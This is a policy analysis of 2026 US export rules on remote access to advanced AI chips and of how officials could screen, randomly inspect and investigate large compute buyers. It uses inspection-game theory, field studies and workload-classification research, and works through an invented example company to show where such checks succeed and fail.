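BIS's interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, applies to chips in data centres abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in Southeast Asia had grown by renting chips to Chinese companies that could not buy them. (The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence", or SI, as a recent executive order requires.) Because the rule is "interim final", it already applies while BIS takes public comments until January 2027, and details may change.

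Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company is included. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications case by case. Lawyers have questioned its authority over remote access, because BIS previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export rules, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

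The 12 million TPP can be at one site or spread over "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot avoid the trigger by splitting one customer's chips between two connected buildings. A customer might avoid it by renting 500 H100s from each of two unconnected operators, since each would supply about 7.9 million TPP. It is also unclear how to count several customers at one site. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, their combined 15.8 million TPP is above the trigger, but each company uses only about 1.6 million. Katten advise operators to track compute for each customer group, and Morrison Foerster suggest that companies consider commenting on how compute should be added up.

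The rule also covers indirect access. A data centre may rent to a company in, say, Japan that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to it. If the chip supplier has reason to know this, the supplier needs a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The data centre therefore has to ask about its customer's customers as well as screening the customer itself.

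To make suppliers ask about a foreign data centre's customers, BIS treats missing information as a warning. A supplier must obtain details of the data centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. According to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026), if the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the concern before going ahead. This gives data centres a strong reason to keep files on their customers. The presumption is less useful when a data centre provides a complete file on a customer that is a well-disguised shell company.

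The rule can also apply to chips already installed. If a data centre later starts to supply a Chinese company above the trigger, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so before publication have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that don't will face future export restrictions.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS sees a higher risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions monthly. Holland & Knight also describe a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

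The licence requirement for data centres has an exception for compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products or videos. The supplier must report the customer's name, the amount of compute and the checks it made. Katten warn that another passage of the rule appears to require operators to obtain a licence for these systems after 90 days. If the exception stands, a Chinese company could rent any amount of compute by claiming to run a recommender system, and the data centre would need a way to check the claim.

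The November rule therefore applies some form of the first five screening steps to many foreign data centres, but only to look for companies from certain countries. It does not require anyone to identify an American, British or Emirati buyer that is training an undeclared frontier model for itself.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when violators are rare. Suppose a provider has 100,000 customers, five of them violators, and its screen flags 90% of violators and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 4.5 violators on average and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only about one in 223 flagged customers is a violator.

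The share of flags that are correct is *dv* / (*dv* + *f*(*N* − *v*)), where *N* is the number of customers, *v* the number of violators, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. With 30 large buyers, two of them violators, the same screen flags 1.8 violators and 0.28 innocent buyers on average, so 87% of flags are correct. The share is higher because one buyer in 15 is a violator, compared with one customer in 20,000.

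All these numbers are invented, and the result for the small group depends heavily on them, as the following table shows.

| Customers | Violators | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Violators flagged | Innocent customers flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 | 0.28 | 87% |
| 30 | 1 | 90% | 1% | 0.9 | 0.29 | 76% |
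| 30 | 2 | 90% | 10% | 1.8 | 2.8 | 39% |
| 30 | 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.2 | 0.28 | 42% |

The 10% false-alarm rate may be realistic for large buyers, which often have foreign investors, complicated ownership and unusual orders. The 10% detection rate is a guess at how often document checks would catch well-prepared shell companies. Before screening, a buyer in the group of 30 has a 6.7% chance of being a violator. Passing a screen that detects 90% of violators lowers that chance to 0.7%, but passing one that detects 10% lowers it only to 6.1%.

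A second check can make flags from the large group more useful. If officials retested every flagged customer with an independent test of the same accuracy, about four violators and ten innocent customers would still be flagged. But rechecking the same incorporation papers is not an independent test, and officials would probably repeat the same mistakes. They need different evidence, such as bank records or an interview.

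If each of the roughly 1,000 flags took an official two days to check, the work would occupy about nine people for a year. Spending two weeks on each of the 30 large buyers would take one person less than a year and a half. Because there are so few large buyers, officials can examine all of them, including those that passed screening.

### Which gaps an investigator can fill

An investigator is most useful when a buyer's documents are genuine but its story is false. In an interview, a hired director may struggle to explain who pays the bills, who hired the engineers and what the company plans to do with a model that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. An investigator can also look for the answers in payment and staff records, which a provider would rarely see.

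The customer's stated purpose is also worth investigating. A data centre operator has little reason to challenge a valuable customer that claims to run a recommender system, and may have promised not to look at the customer's work. An investigator could ask the customer to show the product and explain why it needs so many chips, which a company with no shoppers or viewers would struggle to do.

Investigators could also ask a buyer for all its compute contracts and add them up, which would expose a purchase split among three providers. Because they need not limit themselves to foreign customers, they could examine American buyers, which neither the 2024 proposal nor the November rule would have singled out for scrutiny. They could also examine companies that train models on their own chips.

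Government investigators would add little to list matching or metering, which software does faster and more consistently. They would also face some of the same obstacles as a provider. If a buyer is owned through a company in a country that keeps company ownership secret, for example, an investigator may be unable to identify the real owners without help from that country's government.

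## Choosing whom to check

A small team could review the paperwork of 30 large buyers every year. Visiting a buyer, interviewing its staff and finding out what it ran on its chips takes much longer, so the team has to choose whom to visit. It can draw names at random, pick the buyers that look riskiest, or visit every buyer in turn on a schedule. Regulators of factories, taxpayers and audit firms use all three methods, and economists have measured how well some of them work. No such programme has existed for compute buyers, so the closest evidence comes from these other fields.

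### Random draws

Suppose that a list contains *N* buyers, that *d* of them are breaking a rule, and that officials visit *n* buyers drawn at random. The chance that the draw includes at least one violator is

1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of different ways to pick *n* buyers from *N*. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only innocent buyers.

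If two of 30 buyers are violators and officials visit ten buyers at random, they have a 56% chance of visiting at least one violator. Officials may miss a violation during a visit, and if they detect it only 60% of the time, the chance of catching at least one violator falls to about 36%. Both the 60% and the number of violators are invented, since nobody has measured either.

An individual violator has a one-in-three chance of a visit and a 60% chance of detection if visited, so its overall chance of detection is 20%, however many other violators there are.

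Random selection takes more staff as the list of buyers grows. World chip supply, as calculated earlier, would allow at most about 3,000 further companies to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. Giving each of them the same one-in-three chance of a visit would take 1,000 checks a year, which at two weeks per check is full-time work for more than 40 people. If the team could still make only ten visits, and two of the 3,000 buyers were violators, the chance of visiting at least one of them would be 0.7%.

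Finding no violations in a random draw is also weak evidence that buyers are complying. If six of the 30 buyers were violators, ten random visits would miss all six about 6.5% of the time, even if every visit to a violator uncovered the violation. After a clean first year, officials could rule out widespread cheating, but not a handful of violators.

### The penalty needed to deter

A visit can also prevent violations by buyers who fear one. A buyer that thinks only about money will comply if

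chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation

At a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed five times the gain to deter a violation. This assumes that the violator keeps the gain even if caught, as a developer might if it had already copied the finished model elsewhere. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) models arms control with a violator that gains only if it escapes detection. In that case, a penalty of more than four times the gain is enough.

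The next table shows the first version applied to a list of 30 buyers, two of them violators. A visit to a violator again detects the violation 60% of the time.

| Random visits a year | Draw includes at least one violator | Officials detect at least one | Each violator's chance of detection | Penalty must exceed the gain by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 19% | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 56% | 36% | 20% | 5 |
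| 15 | 76% | 51% | 30% | 3.3 |
| 20 | 90% | 64% | 40% | 2.5 |
| 30 | 100% | 84% | 60% | 1.7 |

The penalties needed for deterrence could be very large. Heim and Egan estimated in 2023 that a run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $350 million. If a buyer expected an unlawful run to bring in that much profit, then at a 20% chance of detection only a penalty above $1.75 billion would deter it. A shell company with no other assets could not pay, so fining it would matter little to the people behind it. The penalty would have to fall on the beneficial owners or take away something money cannot replace, such as access to advanced chips.

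Doubling the number of visits from ten to 20 halves the penalty required, and so does raising the detection rate from 30% to 60% at ten visits. A team that can manage only ten visits a year may find it cheaper to improve them than to add more.

### Why unpredictable visits work better

The deterrence condition treats the rate of visits as fixed, but officials and buyers each respond to what the other does. Game theorists have studied such situations since the 1960s, at first for arms control, as Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe in their survey *Inspection games*. In an inspection game, an inspector has too few inspections to cover everything, and an inspectee may gain by breaking a rule.

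Avenhaus explains the idea with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If every passenger bought a ticket, the transport association could save money by withdrawing its inspectors. Passengers would then stop paying, and it would be worth sending the inspectors back. In the only stable outcome, or equilibrium, both sides act partly at random and neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The inspectors then check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, they would check one passenger in 20.

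Replacing the fare with the gain from a violation, and the fine with the penalty, gives the break-even point of the deterrence condition. The model also predicts that the share of passengers who travel without a ticket equals the cost of one check divided by the fine, which would be 2.5% at €1.50 per check. This prediction applies less well to compute because it assumes that the inspector wants to make money from fines, whereas a government checks compute buyers to prevent harm.

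Avenhaus reports that the actual rate of checks in Munich was close to the model's prediction, yet the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. One explanation he gives is that habitual fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. If so, the average rate of checks overstated how likely habitual dodgers were to be checked. A compute buyer that learns of a visit two months ahead has a similar advantage.

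False alarms create another problem. If false accusations harm both sides, an inspector who expects everyone to comply would rather not inspect, and an inspectee who knows this has a reason to violate. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can avoid this by committing publicly and credibly, in advance, to inspections strict enough to make a violation unprofitable. A compute team could make such a commitment by publishing how many visits it will make each year while keeping secret which buyers it will visit.

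Even if officials keep the names of their targets secret, buyers can count past inspections to judge how likely another one is. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses a game between an inspector, who has fewer inspections than periods, and an inspectee, who sees each inspection happen. Suppose that officials will visit a buyer once in the next four quarters, that a visit always catches a violation in progress, and that the penalty equals the gain from a violation. Under the paper's formula, officials visit with a probability of 1/5 in the first quarter and, if they have not yet visited, 1/4 in the second, 1/3 in the third and 1 in the fourth. The overall chance of a visit is therefore 20% in each of the first three quarters and 40% in the last.

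If officials commit to visiting each buyer exactly once a year, a buyer will comply until its visit and can then violate the rules freely for the rest of the year. A buyer visited in February would have ten months left, enough time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes three months on 32,500 H100s.

Officials can close this gap by putting buyers back into the draw after a visit. Suppose they make ten visits a year, spread evenly over the quarters, and draw each one from the full list of 30 buyers. Each buyer then has a one-in-12 chance of a visit every quarter, including the quarter after a visit. The chance of at least one visit in the year falls slightly, from 33% to 29%, because officials sometimes draw the same name twice. The gap also matters less if a visit can uncover past violations, which depends on what records the buyer has to keep.

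### What field studies show about random and targeted inspections

The best evidence that random inspections change behaviour comes from workplace safety. From 1996 to 2006, California's safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but did not. Relative to the others, injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The inspected firms did not have lower sales or employment and were no more likely to close.

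The comparison is weaker than a true randomised trial. The three researchers did not have the regulator's original list of eligible firms, so they chose the comparison group themselves, matching firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms selected in the draw. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rated the evidence "moderate" in its review of the paper, although it accepts that the inspections caused at least part of the improvement.

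In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) explained why the researchers had used insurance claims to measure injuries. Inspectors often find that a firm's own injury log is incomplete and order the firm to keep a better one, so recorded injuries can go up after an inspection even if the workplace has become safer. Similarly, if a first round of visits led compute buyers to declare more of their training runs, an official who counted declarations might conclude that the visits had made things worse.

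Levine also told Congress that the study could not measure how the threat of an inspection affected other workplaces. The study is therefore less useful to a compute team, which would rely mainly on that threat. Most workplace injuries are accidents that the employer would also like to avoid, so an inspector who points out a hazard helps the employer too, but a buyer that conceals its owner already knows what it is doing wrong.

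Inspections work even better when regulators choose the workplaces well. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) programme that assigned some inspections at random. The programme covered the most dangerous workplaces outside construction, with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries (9%) over the next five years.

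Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to work out which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have done nearly as well. In a later article, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), they estimated that better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injuries over a decade. OSHA had usually chosen workplaces by their past injury records, which are a poor guide to how dangerous a workplace is today.

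Past records have a more serious weakness when they come from the firms themselves. *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (The Regulatory Review, 2013) describes OSHA enforcement data showing that choosing firms by their reported injury rates sent inspectors to many that were fully compliant. This method also missed dangerous firms whose inaccurate reports showed few injuries. A compute team that ranked buyers by how much training they declared would make the same mistake and spend its time on the most honest developers.

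A compute team could not copy the machine-learning method, because Johnson and colleagues had data on tens of thousands of workplaces, while a list of 30 buyers with few or no known violations would give an algorithm almost nothing to learn from. The team could still choose the buyers where a visit would make the most difference. A visit to a little-known company with 40,000 chips might reveal more than a visit to OpenAI, which is among the largest users of compute but which journalists, investors and several governments already watch closely.

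### When random visits add little

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a less encouraging result for random inspections. The researchers ran an experiment with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, using a sample of 960 industrial plants (the figure given in a summary by the research centre J-PAL). The regulator doubled the inspection rate at some plants and assigned the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

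This is probably because the regulator already knew roughly which plants to visit. When its staff chose, they inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might inspect those they expected to be the dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection chosen in this way reduces pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from simulations with a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain than the weak effect of the extra visits, which they observed directly. An earlier version of the study, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014), found that the average random visit cost the plant about half as much as a normal visit, since it was less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

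The results from California and Gujarat are compatible because the random inspections covered different kinds of sites. California's regulator drew its random sample only from dangerous industries, so every inspection had a fair chance of finding problems. In Gujarat, the random visits supplemented heavy targeting and mostly went to plants that the staff had good reason to leave alone. Random selection seems to work best within a group that is already risky. Frontier-scale buyers are such a group in the sense that a violation by any of them could be serious.

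How well inspectors use their discretion also depends on what they can see. In Gujarat, where smoke and waste water give some clues, Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator still had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Compute officials would have fewer clues, because a data centre training an undeclared model looks much like one running video recommendations. With no past cases to learn from, they may have little more than a hunch about which buyer to visit.

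### Combining risk scores with a draw

Officials can divide their visits between the riskiest buyers and a random sample of the rest. To score risk, they could use the high-risk signs that Egan and Heim want providers to report, along with changes over time, such as a customer buying far more compute than its stated project needs.

Suppose officials visit 12 of 30 buyers each year. If they choose all 12 at random, every violator has a 40% chance of a visit. If they instead visit the six buyers with the highest scores and draw the other six at random from the remaining 24, a violator in the top six is certain to be visited and any other violator has a 25% chance. The split gives violators a higher average chance of a visit than the fully random draw if the score places a violator in the top six more than 20% of the time, the rate expected from picking six names at random. If the score does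 so 50% of the time, a violator's average chance of a visit rises to 62.5%.

Even a mediocre score therefore helps, provided that buyers cannot manipulate it. A violator that learns the criteria can hire directors with unremarkable backgrounds and increase its orders slowly. Its chance of a visit then falls to 25%, which is lower than under the pure draw, but it would be zero without the six random visits. The random visits also let officials test the score. If they keep finding violations among low-scoring buyers, the score is based on the wrong criteria.

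Random selection also has an advantage in fairness, because a company has less reason to take offence at being chosen by lottery than by a risk score. An American start-up with a Chinese-born director might reasonably object if its score led to a visit every year. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge concerns about the transparency of algorithmic scores.

### Using other people's records to direct checks

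A tax experiment in Denmark shows where checks are most likely to find something. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of 42,784 taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

People evaded tax mainly on income that nobody else reported. An employer or bank often tells the tax authority what it has paid someone, and the authority can compare this with the person's own return. The evasion rate was 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported, according to an earlier version of the study by Kleven and colleagues. Overall evasion was low because third parties reported 95% of all income.

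*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that letters announcing a high probability of a future audit also brought in substantial extra tax, because people thought the authority was more likely to catch them. This is direct evidence for the deterrent effect that the California study could not measure. It comes from ordinary taxpayers, though, many of whom may never have thought hard about their chances of an audit. A company that hires lawyers to set up shell companies would probably judge the real risk more accurately and react less to a letter.

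The provider's record of chip-hours is the compute equivalent of an employer's report. If the provider reports honestly, a buyer would find it hard to understate how much it rented, so officials have little reason to use their visits to confirm the amount. They would find more by checking what only the buyer reports, such as who really controls it, what it trained, and how much it computed on its own chips. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory mostly use chips owned by their corporate groups, so they would be the clearest cases of self-reporting, even if nobody suspects them of wrongdoing.

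Cloud companies may be less reliable reporters than Danish employers. The employers routinely report on millions of people and rarely have much to gain from helping one of them hide a salary, but a cloud company that gets a third of its revenue from one customer has a strong interest in keeping that customer happy. Officials could test the company's honesty by comparing its records with those of an independent party, such as its electricity supplier or the company that sold it the chips.

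### Checking everyone on a schedule

US oversight of audit firms combines a fixed schedule with risk-based and random selection. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It inspects a firm every year if the firm regularly audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years, with a few exceptions, if it audits 100 or fewer. According to the PCAOB's *Investor Bulletin*, over 1,600 firms are registered with the board, which inspected more than 230 of them in 2024 and reviewed over 900 of their audits.

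A large audit firm knows that inspectors will come, but it does not know which audits they will review and has no say in the choice. Inspectors choose some audits by risk, looking at factors such as economic trends, the size of the audited company and the firm's inspection history. They pick the rest at random "to provide an element of unpredictability", according to PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections*. Because they review completed work, a firm cannot pass by being careful only during the week of the visit.

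A compute team could organise its work in the same way. It might visit every buyer above 10^26 FLOP once a year and smaller ones every three years, then choose at random what to examine. A random choice from the buyer's own list of projects would never include an undeclared one, so officials would do better to pick random weeks from the provider's billing records and ask what the chips were used for.

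The formula for drawing buyers also works for drawing weeks to ask a buyer about. A 90-day training run takes up about 13 of the 52 weeks in a year. If officials pick five weeks at random, the chance that at least one falls within the run is 1 − C(39, 5)/C(52, 5), or 78%. Officials would still have to recognise a false explanation. But asking five well-chosen questions about specific weeks takes far less time than reviewing the whole year, and the buyer cannot prepare for them without inventing a consistent account of all 52 weeks.

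Annual visits to 30 buyers are affordable, and they avoid arguments about why officials picked one company and not its competitor. But most visits would go to companies that are doing nothing wrong (28 a year if two of the 30 are violators), and inspectors who have seen 50 honest companies in a row may become less attentive. Once the list reaches several hundred buyers, a small team can't realistically visit each one every year, and a schedule that varies by size, like the PCAOB's, becomes more useful.

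The PCAOB's inspectors can see what the auditor kept on file, but they have no direct access to the audited company's management or books. As a result, they often cannot tell whether a poor audit has concealed a real error in the company's accounts. Officials who check only compute providers would face the same limit. They may see from a cloud company's customer files that its screening was careless without learning whether any customer was dishonest.

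### Buyers who are not on the list

All of these methods start from a list, and a buyer with something to hide will try to stay off it. If half of all violators are missing from the list and each visit to a violator has a 60% chance of detecting the violation, visiting every listed buyer catches only 30% of violators on average. More frequent visits could make the problem worse by giving violators a stronger reason to stay off the list.

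How serious this problem is depends on how the buyer hides. A shell company that rents a frontier-scale cluster still appears in the provider's records under its own name, so a random draw can select it as easily as it can select Anthropic. Officials don't need to know who owns the company before they visit, because the visit is meant to find that out. If providers had to report every customer above the threshold, a buyer could not stay off the list by hiding its owner.

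A buyer could stay off the list by splitting its orders between providers, renting through an intermediary, using a provider that does not report to the government, or buying chips on the resale market. Supplier records and leads can help fill these gaps, but neither fills all of them.

Providers could find some split orders by comparing customer lists. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies learn which customers they have in common without revealing the others. A customer must appear on both lists under the same identifier, such as a tax number or a director's passport number. If a buyer uses a separate shell company for each provider, with different directors, the method will not find a match. It would therefore catch determined evaders less often than careless buyers or honest ones whose combined use crosses the threshold.

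Officials can use chip sales records to find companies that own their hardware and never deal with a cloud provider. But comparing total sales with the chips held by known owners would not expose one hidden buyer. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needed only about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and estimates of even the largest companies' holdings have much larger margins of error than that. Officials would have to trace individual shipments from seller to buyer, and they would lose track of the chips wherever a reseller keeps no records or falsifies them.

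Whistleblower rewards and dark-web searches could produce leads on buyers who appear in no one's records. Egan and Heim suggest both but offer no evidence on how many hidden buyers either would find. There is some reason for optimism about whistleblowers, because a frontier training run needs skilled engineers who can easily find other jobs, and any of them could report it. Engineers who live in a country that supports the project would take a much greater risk by reporting it.

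In the Megaspeed investigation, officials followed up a lead about diverted chips by asking the supplier, Nvidia, for its sales records. But Megaspeed was operating openly under its own name, so the case is a weak test of whether officials could find a buyer that was trying to hide.

In the Danish results, evasion was rare where third parties reported and common where they did not. This suggests that if large American cloud companies report their customers and small foreign operators do not, buyers with something to hide will tend to go to the small operators. Extending reporting to more providers would then do more good than visiting buyers already on the list a second time each year.

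Officials can also use leads to estimate how many large buyers the list is missing. Suppose that tips and intelligence identify ten large buyers, eight of which are already among the 30 on the list. This suggests that the list covers about 80% of large buyers, and that the true total is around 37 or 38. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some of the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that a buyer missing from the list is as likely as any other to attract a tip. But a buyer that has worked hard to stay off the list has probably also tried to avoid attracting tips, so the number missing is likely to be higher.

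## How a check is carried out and what the law allows

No government runs spot checks on large compute buyers yet, so this section uses an invented example. Suppose officials randomly select Northmere, a company registered in Singapore, for a check. Northmere is renting 32,500 H100s for 90 days in a Malaysian data centre owned by an American cloud company. It has told the provider it will run a customer-service chatbot based on an open-weight model. At the 2023 price of $5 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $350 million. The chips could perform 10^26 operations in that time, so Northmere might actually be training a frontier model.

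### Opening the file and requesting records

The official in charge first records why the team chose Northmere. This matters if the company later challenges the check, because US courts treat selection under a neutral plan differently from selection at an official's whim. The official then looks up the company's registration, directors, website and job adverts, and compares the names with restricted lists. Within a day or two, these searches can show that Northmere exists and that nobody connected with it is on a list, but not who is behind it. A bare website also proves little, since many honest start-ups avoid publicity.

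The official next asks the provider for the contract, the invoices, the customer file, the bank accounts used to pay, the locations staff logged in from and the network layout Northmere ordered. The official also asks whether other accounts share Northmere's directors or bank details. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for noticing when one entity poses as several customers, so under their proposal the provider should already have checked for these links.

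The invoices are the best evidence in the file because the provider produces them itself. Sometimes they are enough to end a check at once. A customer that rented only 500 H100s for 90 days could not have reached 10^25 FLOP with that provider, even if every chip ran at full speed on 8-bit numbers. Northmere's invoices show that it had enough compute for a frontier run, but not how it used that compute.

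Officials could also ask the chip supplier for serial numbers and delivery addresses. These would help confirm that the provider has the chips it claims to rent out, but would reveal almost nothing about Northmere, which has never owned a chip. The same request is much more useful when a buyer runs its own data centre.

### Tracing the owners and the money

Northmere's only shareholder is a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, so US officials would need help from the authorities there to trace its ownership further.

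Payments may be easier to follow. A shell company can hide its owner, but it still has to receive and spend nearly $120 million a month. The provider knows which bank account paid, and that bank should know where the money came from. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) suggests borrowing the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company's beneficial owners. Such checks would be far too expensive to run on ordinary cloud customers but are affordable for a few very large ones.

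A payment trail proves who paid, but not always who is in charge. An investment fund may pool money from hundreds of people, and a rich backer may be acting for someone else. If the trail ends in a country that does not answer requests, officials have an unexplained source of funds but no proof of wrongdoing.

### Comparing the declared purpose with the provider's data

Officials can test Northmere's claim about its chatbot without reading its code or its customers' messages. The table summarises what a provider can see, according to Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several more.

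| Type of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster data | Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing how the work runs |
| Machine data | Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, by changing how the work runs |
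| Content | Code, training data, settings | No | Providers normally cannot look |

Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably use billing, cluster and machine data to estimate how much compute a customer used and to tell large-scale training from inference. Identifying the model, the training data or the safety tests would require access to the content.

In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the outside world. A chatbot constantly exchanges data with its users, usually more by day than by night. If Northmere's chips ran at a steady rate around the clock for 11 weeks and exchanged little data with the internet, its story is probably false. But there are innocent explanations, such as a company using a finished model to process a huge archive of documents, which could produce much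 the same pattern.

For routine use, Heim and colleagues propose that each provider list its clusters that are large enough for frontier training, collect examples of different jobs running on them, and use those examples to write rules or train a classifier. The provider would then ask customers on those clusters what they are doing, compare their answers with the classifier's output, and investigate doubtful cases.

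The amount of compute is easier to estimate than its purpose, but the estimate is still rough. Northmere's 70 million chip-hours could have gone into one model of 10^26 FLOP or ten models of 10^25, and the bill would be the same. Converting chips to FLOP depends on assumptions such as the chip's peak speed. Heim and colleagues write that a 90-day run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s at 34% of peak speed, but the same calculation with Nvidia's rated speed for 16-bit numbers gives about 38,000.

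In 2024 the evidence for workload classification was encouraging but limited. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They doubt that classifiers would be as accurate in commercial data centres, because researchers had run most of the jobs in such studies themselves, on a narrow range of hardware. They also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error brings an innocent customer under a regulator's scrutiny.

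### Later tests of workload classification

Two papers from 2026 tested classifiers against developers who try to disguise their training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training work.

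The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them. The classifier was right about 95% of the time on average against kinds of disguise it had not seen before. The worst results, between 43% and 87%, came from disguises that exploited inside knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Disguised training on several chips was easier to catch because the chips have to exchange data, and detection rates were at least 99.6%. However, the largest of these tests used eight chips, while Northmere has 32,500.

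Training is hard to hide because it uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. After a model processes a piece of text in training, the developer's software has to work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it, which takes about twice as much computation as processing the text. A developer can spread the work out or mix it with other work to hide it, but both slow the training down.

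Even with a 3% false-alarm rate, a chip-by-chip classifier would let officials easily tell whether a cluster was running a chatbot or training a frontier model, as long as the errors occur at random. If Northmere were really running its chatbot on 32,500 chips, the classifier would flag about 1,000 of them at any moment. If it were training a frontier model, the classifier should flag nearly all of them. But if the chatbot used unusual software that confused the classifier, the false alarms could cover the whole cluster.

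*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) points out that whoever controls the machine's software can invent the chip's own readings or replay old ones from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari accept this and say their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. The problem is smaller for a cloud customer, because the provider normally controls the system that collects the readings. It is serious for a developer that owns its data centre and for a customer that rents whole machines and installs its own operating system.

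Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models that were not in its training data. Training stood out mainly because power drops briefly when the software updates the model.

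The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A classifier trained on the other disguises caught three of them at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth only 48% to 88% of the time, but at least 98% once they added a rule to detect the drop in power. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. If training on a large cluster also slowed by 28%, Northmere's 90-day run would take 125 days and cost about $137 million more.

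The sensor has worked on only one chip of one type. Someone has to install and guard it, which probably means keeping a regulator's staff on site for long periods. It also can't record work that finished before it was installed. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only three ordinary kinds of training, and did not test reinforcement learning, much of which is inference.

### The interview and the site visit

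The officials can now question Northmere about the inconsistencies they have found. They might ask the head of engineering how many people use the chatbot, why the chips need such fast links, and what happened in the three weeks when outside traffic fell to almost nothing. A manager who runs a real chatbot can answer in detail, but a hired director probably can't. Interviews are better at exposing a false story than at confirming a true one, because a competent, well-briefed liar may pass. They also work only if people agree to talk or officials have the power to compel them.

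The two places to visit are Northmere's office and the data centre. At the office, officials can see whether engineers work there and know the project, though an almost empty office proves little when staff work from home. At the data centre, they can count chips, compare serial numbers with the supplier's records and see how the machines are connected.

An end-use check works well for detecting smuggled chips, because an inspector can see that they are missing from the building where they should be. Northmere's chips will be in the right place whether the company is running a chatbot or training an undeclared model, and an inspector cannot tell by looking at a rack what the chips computed last month.

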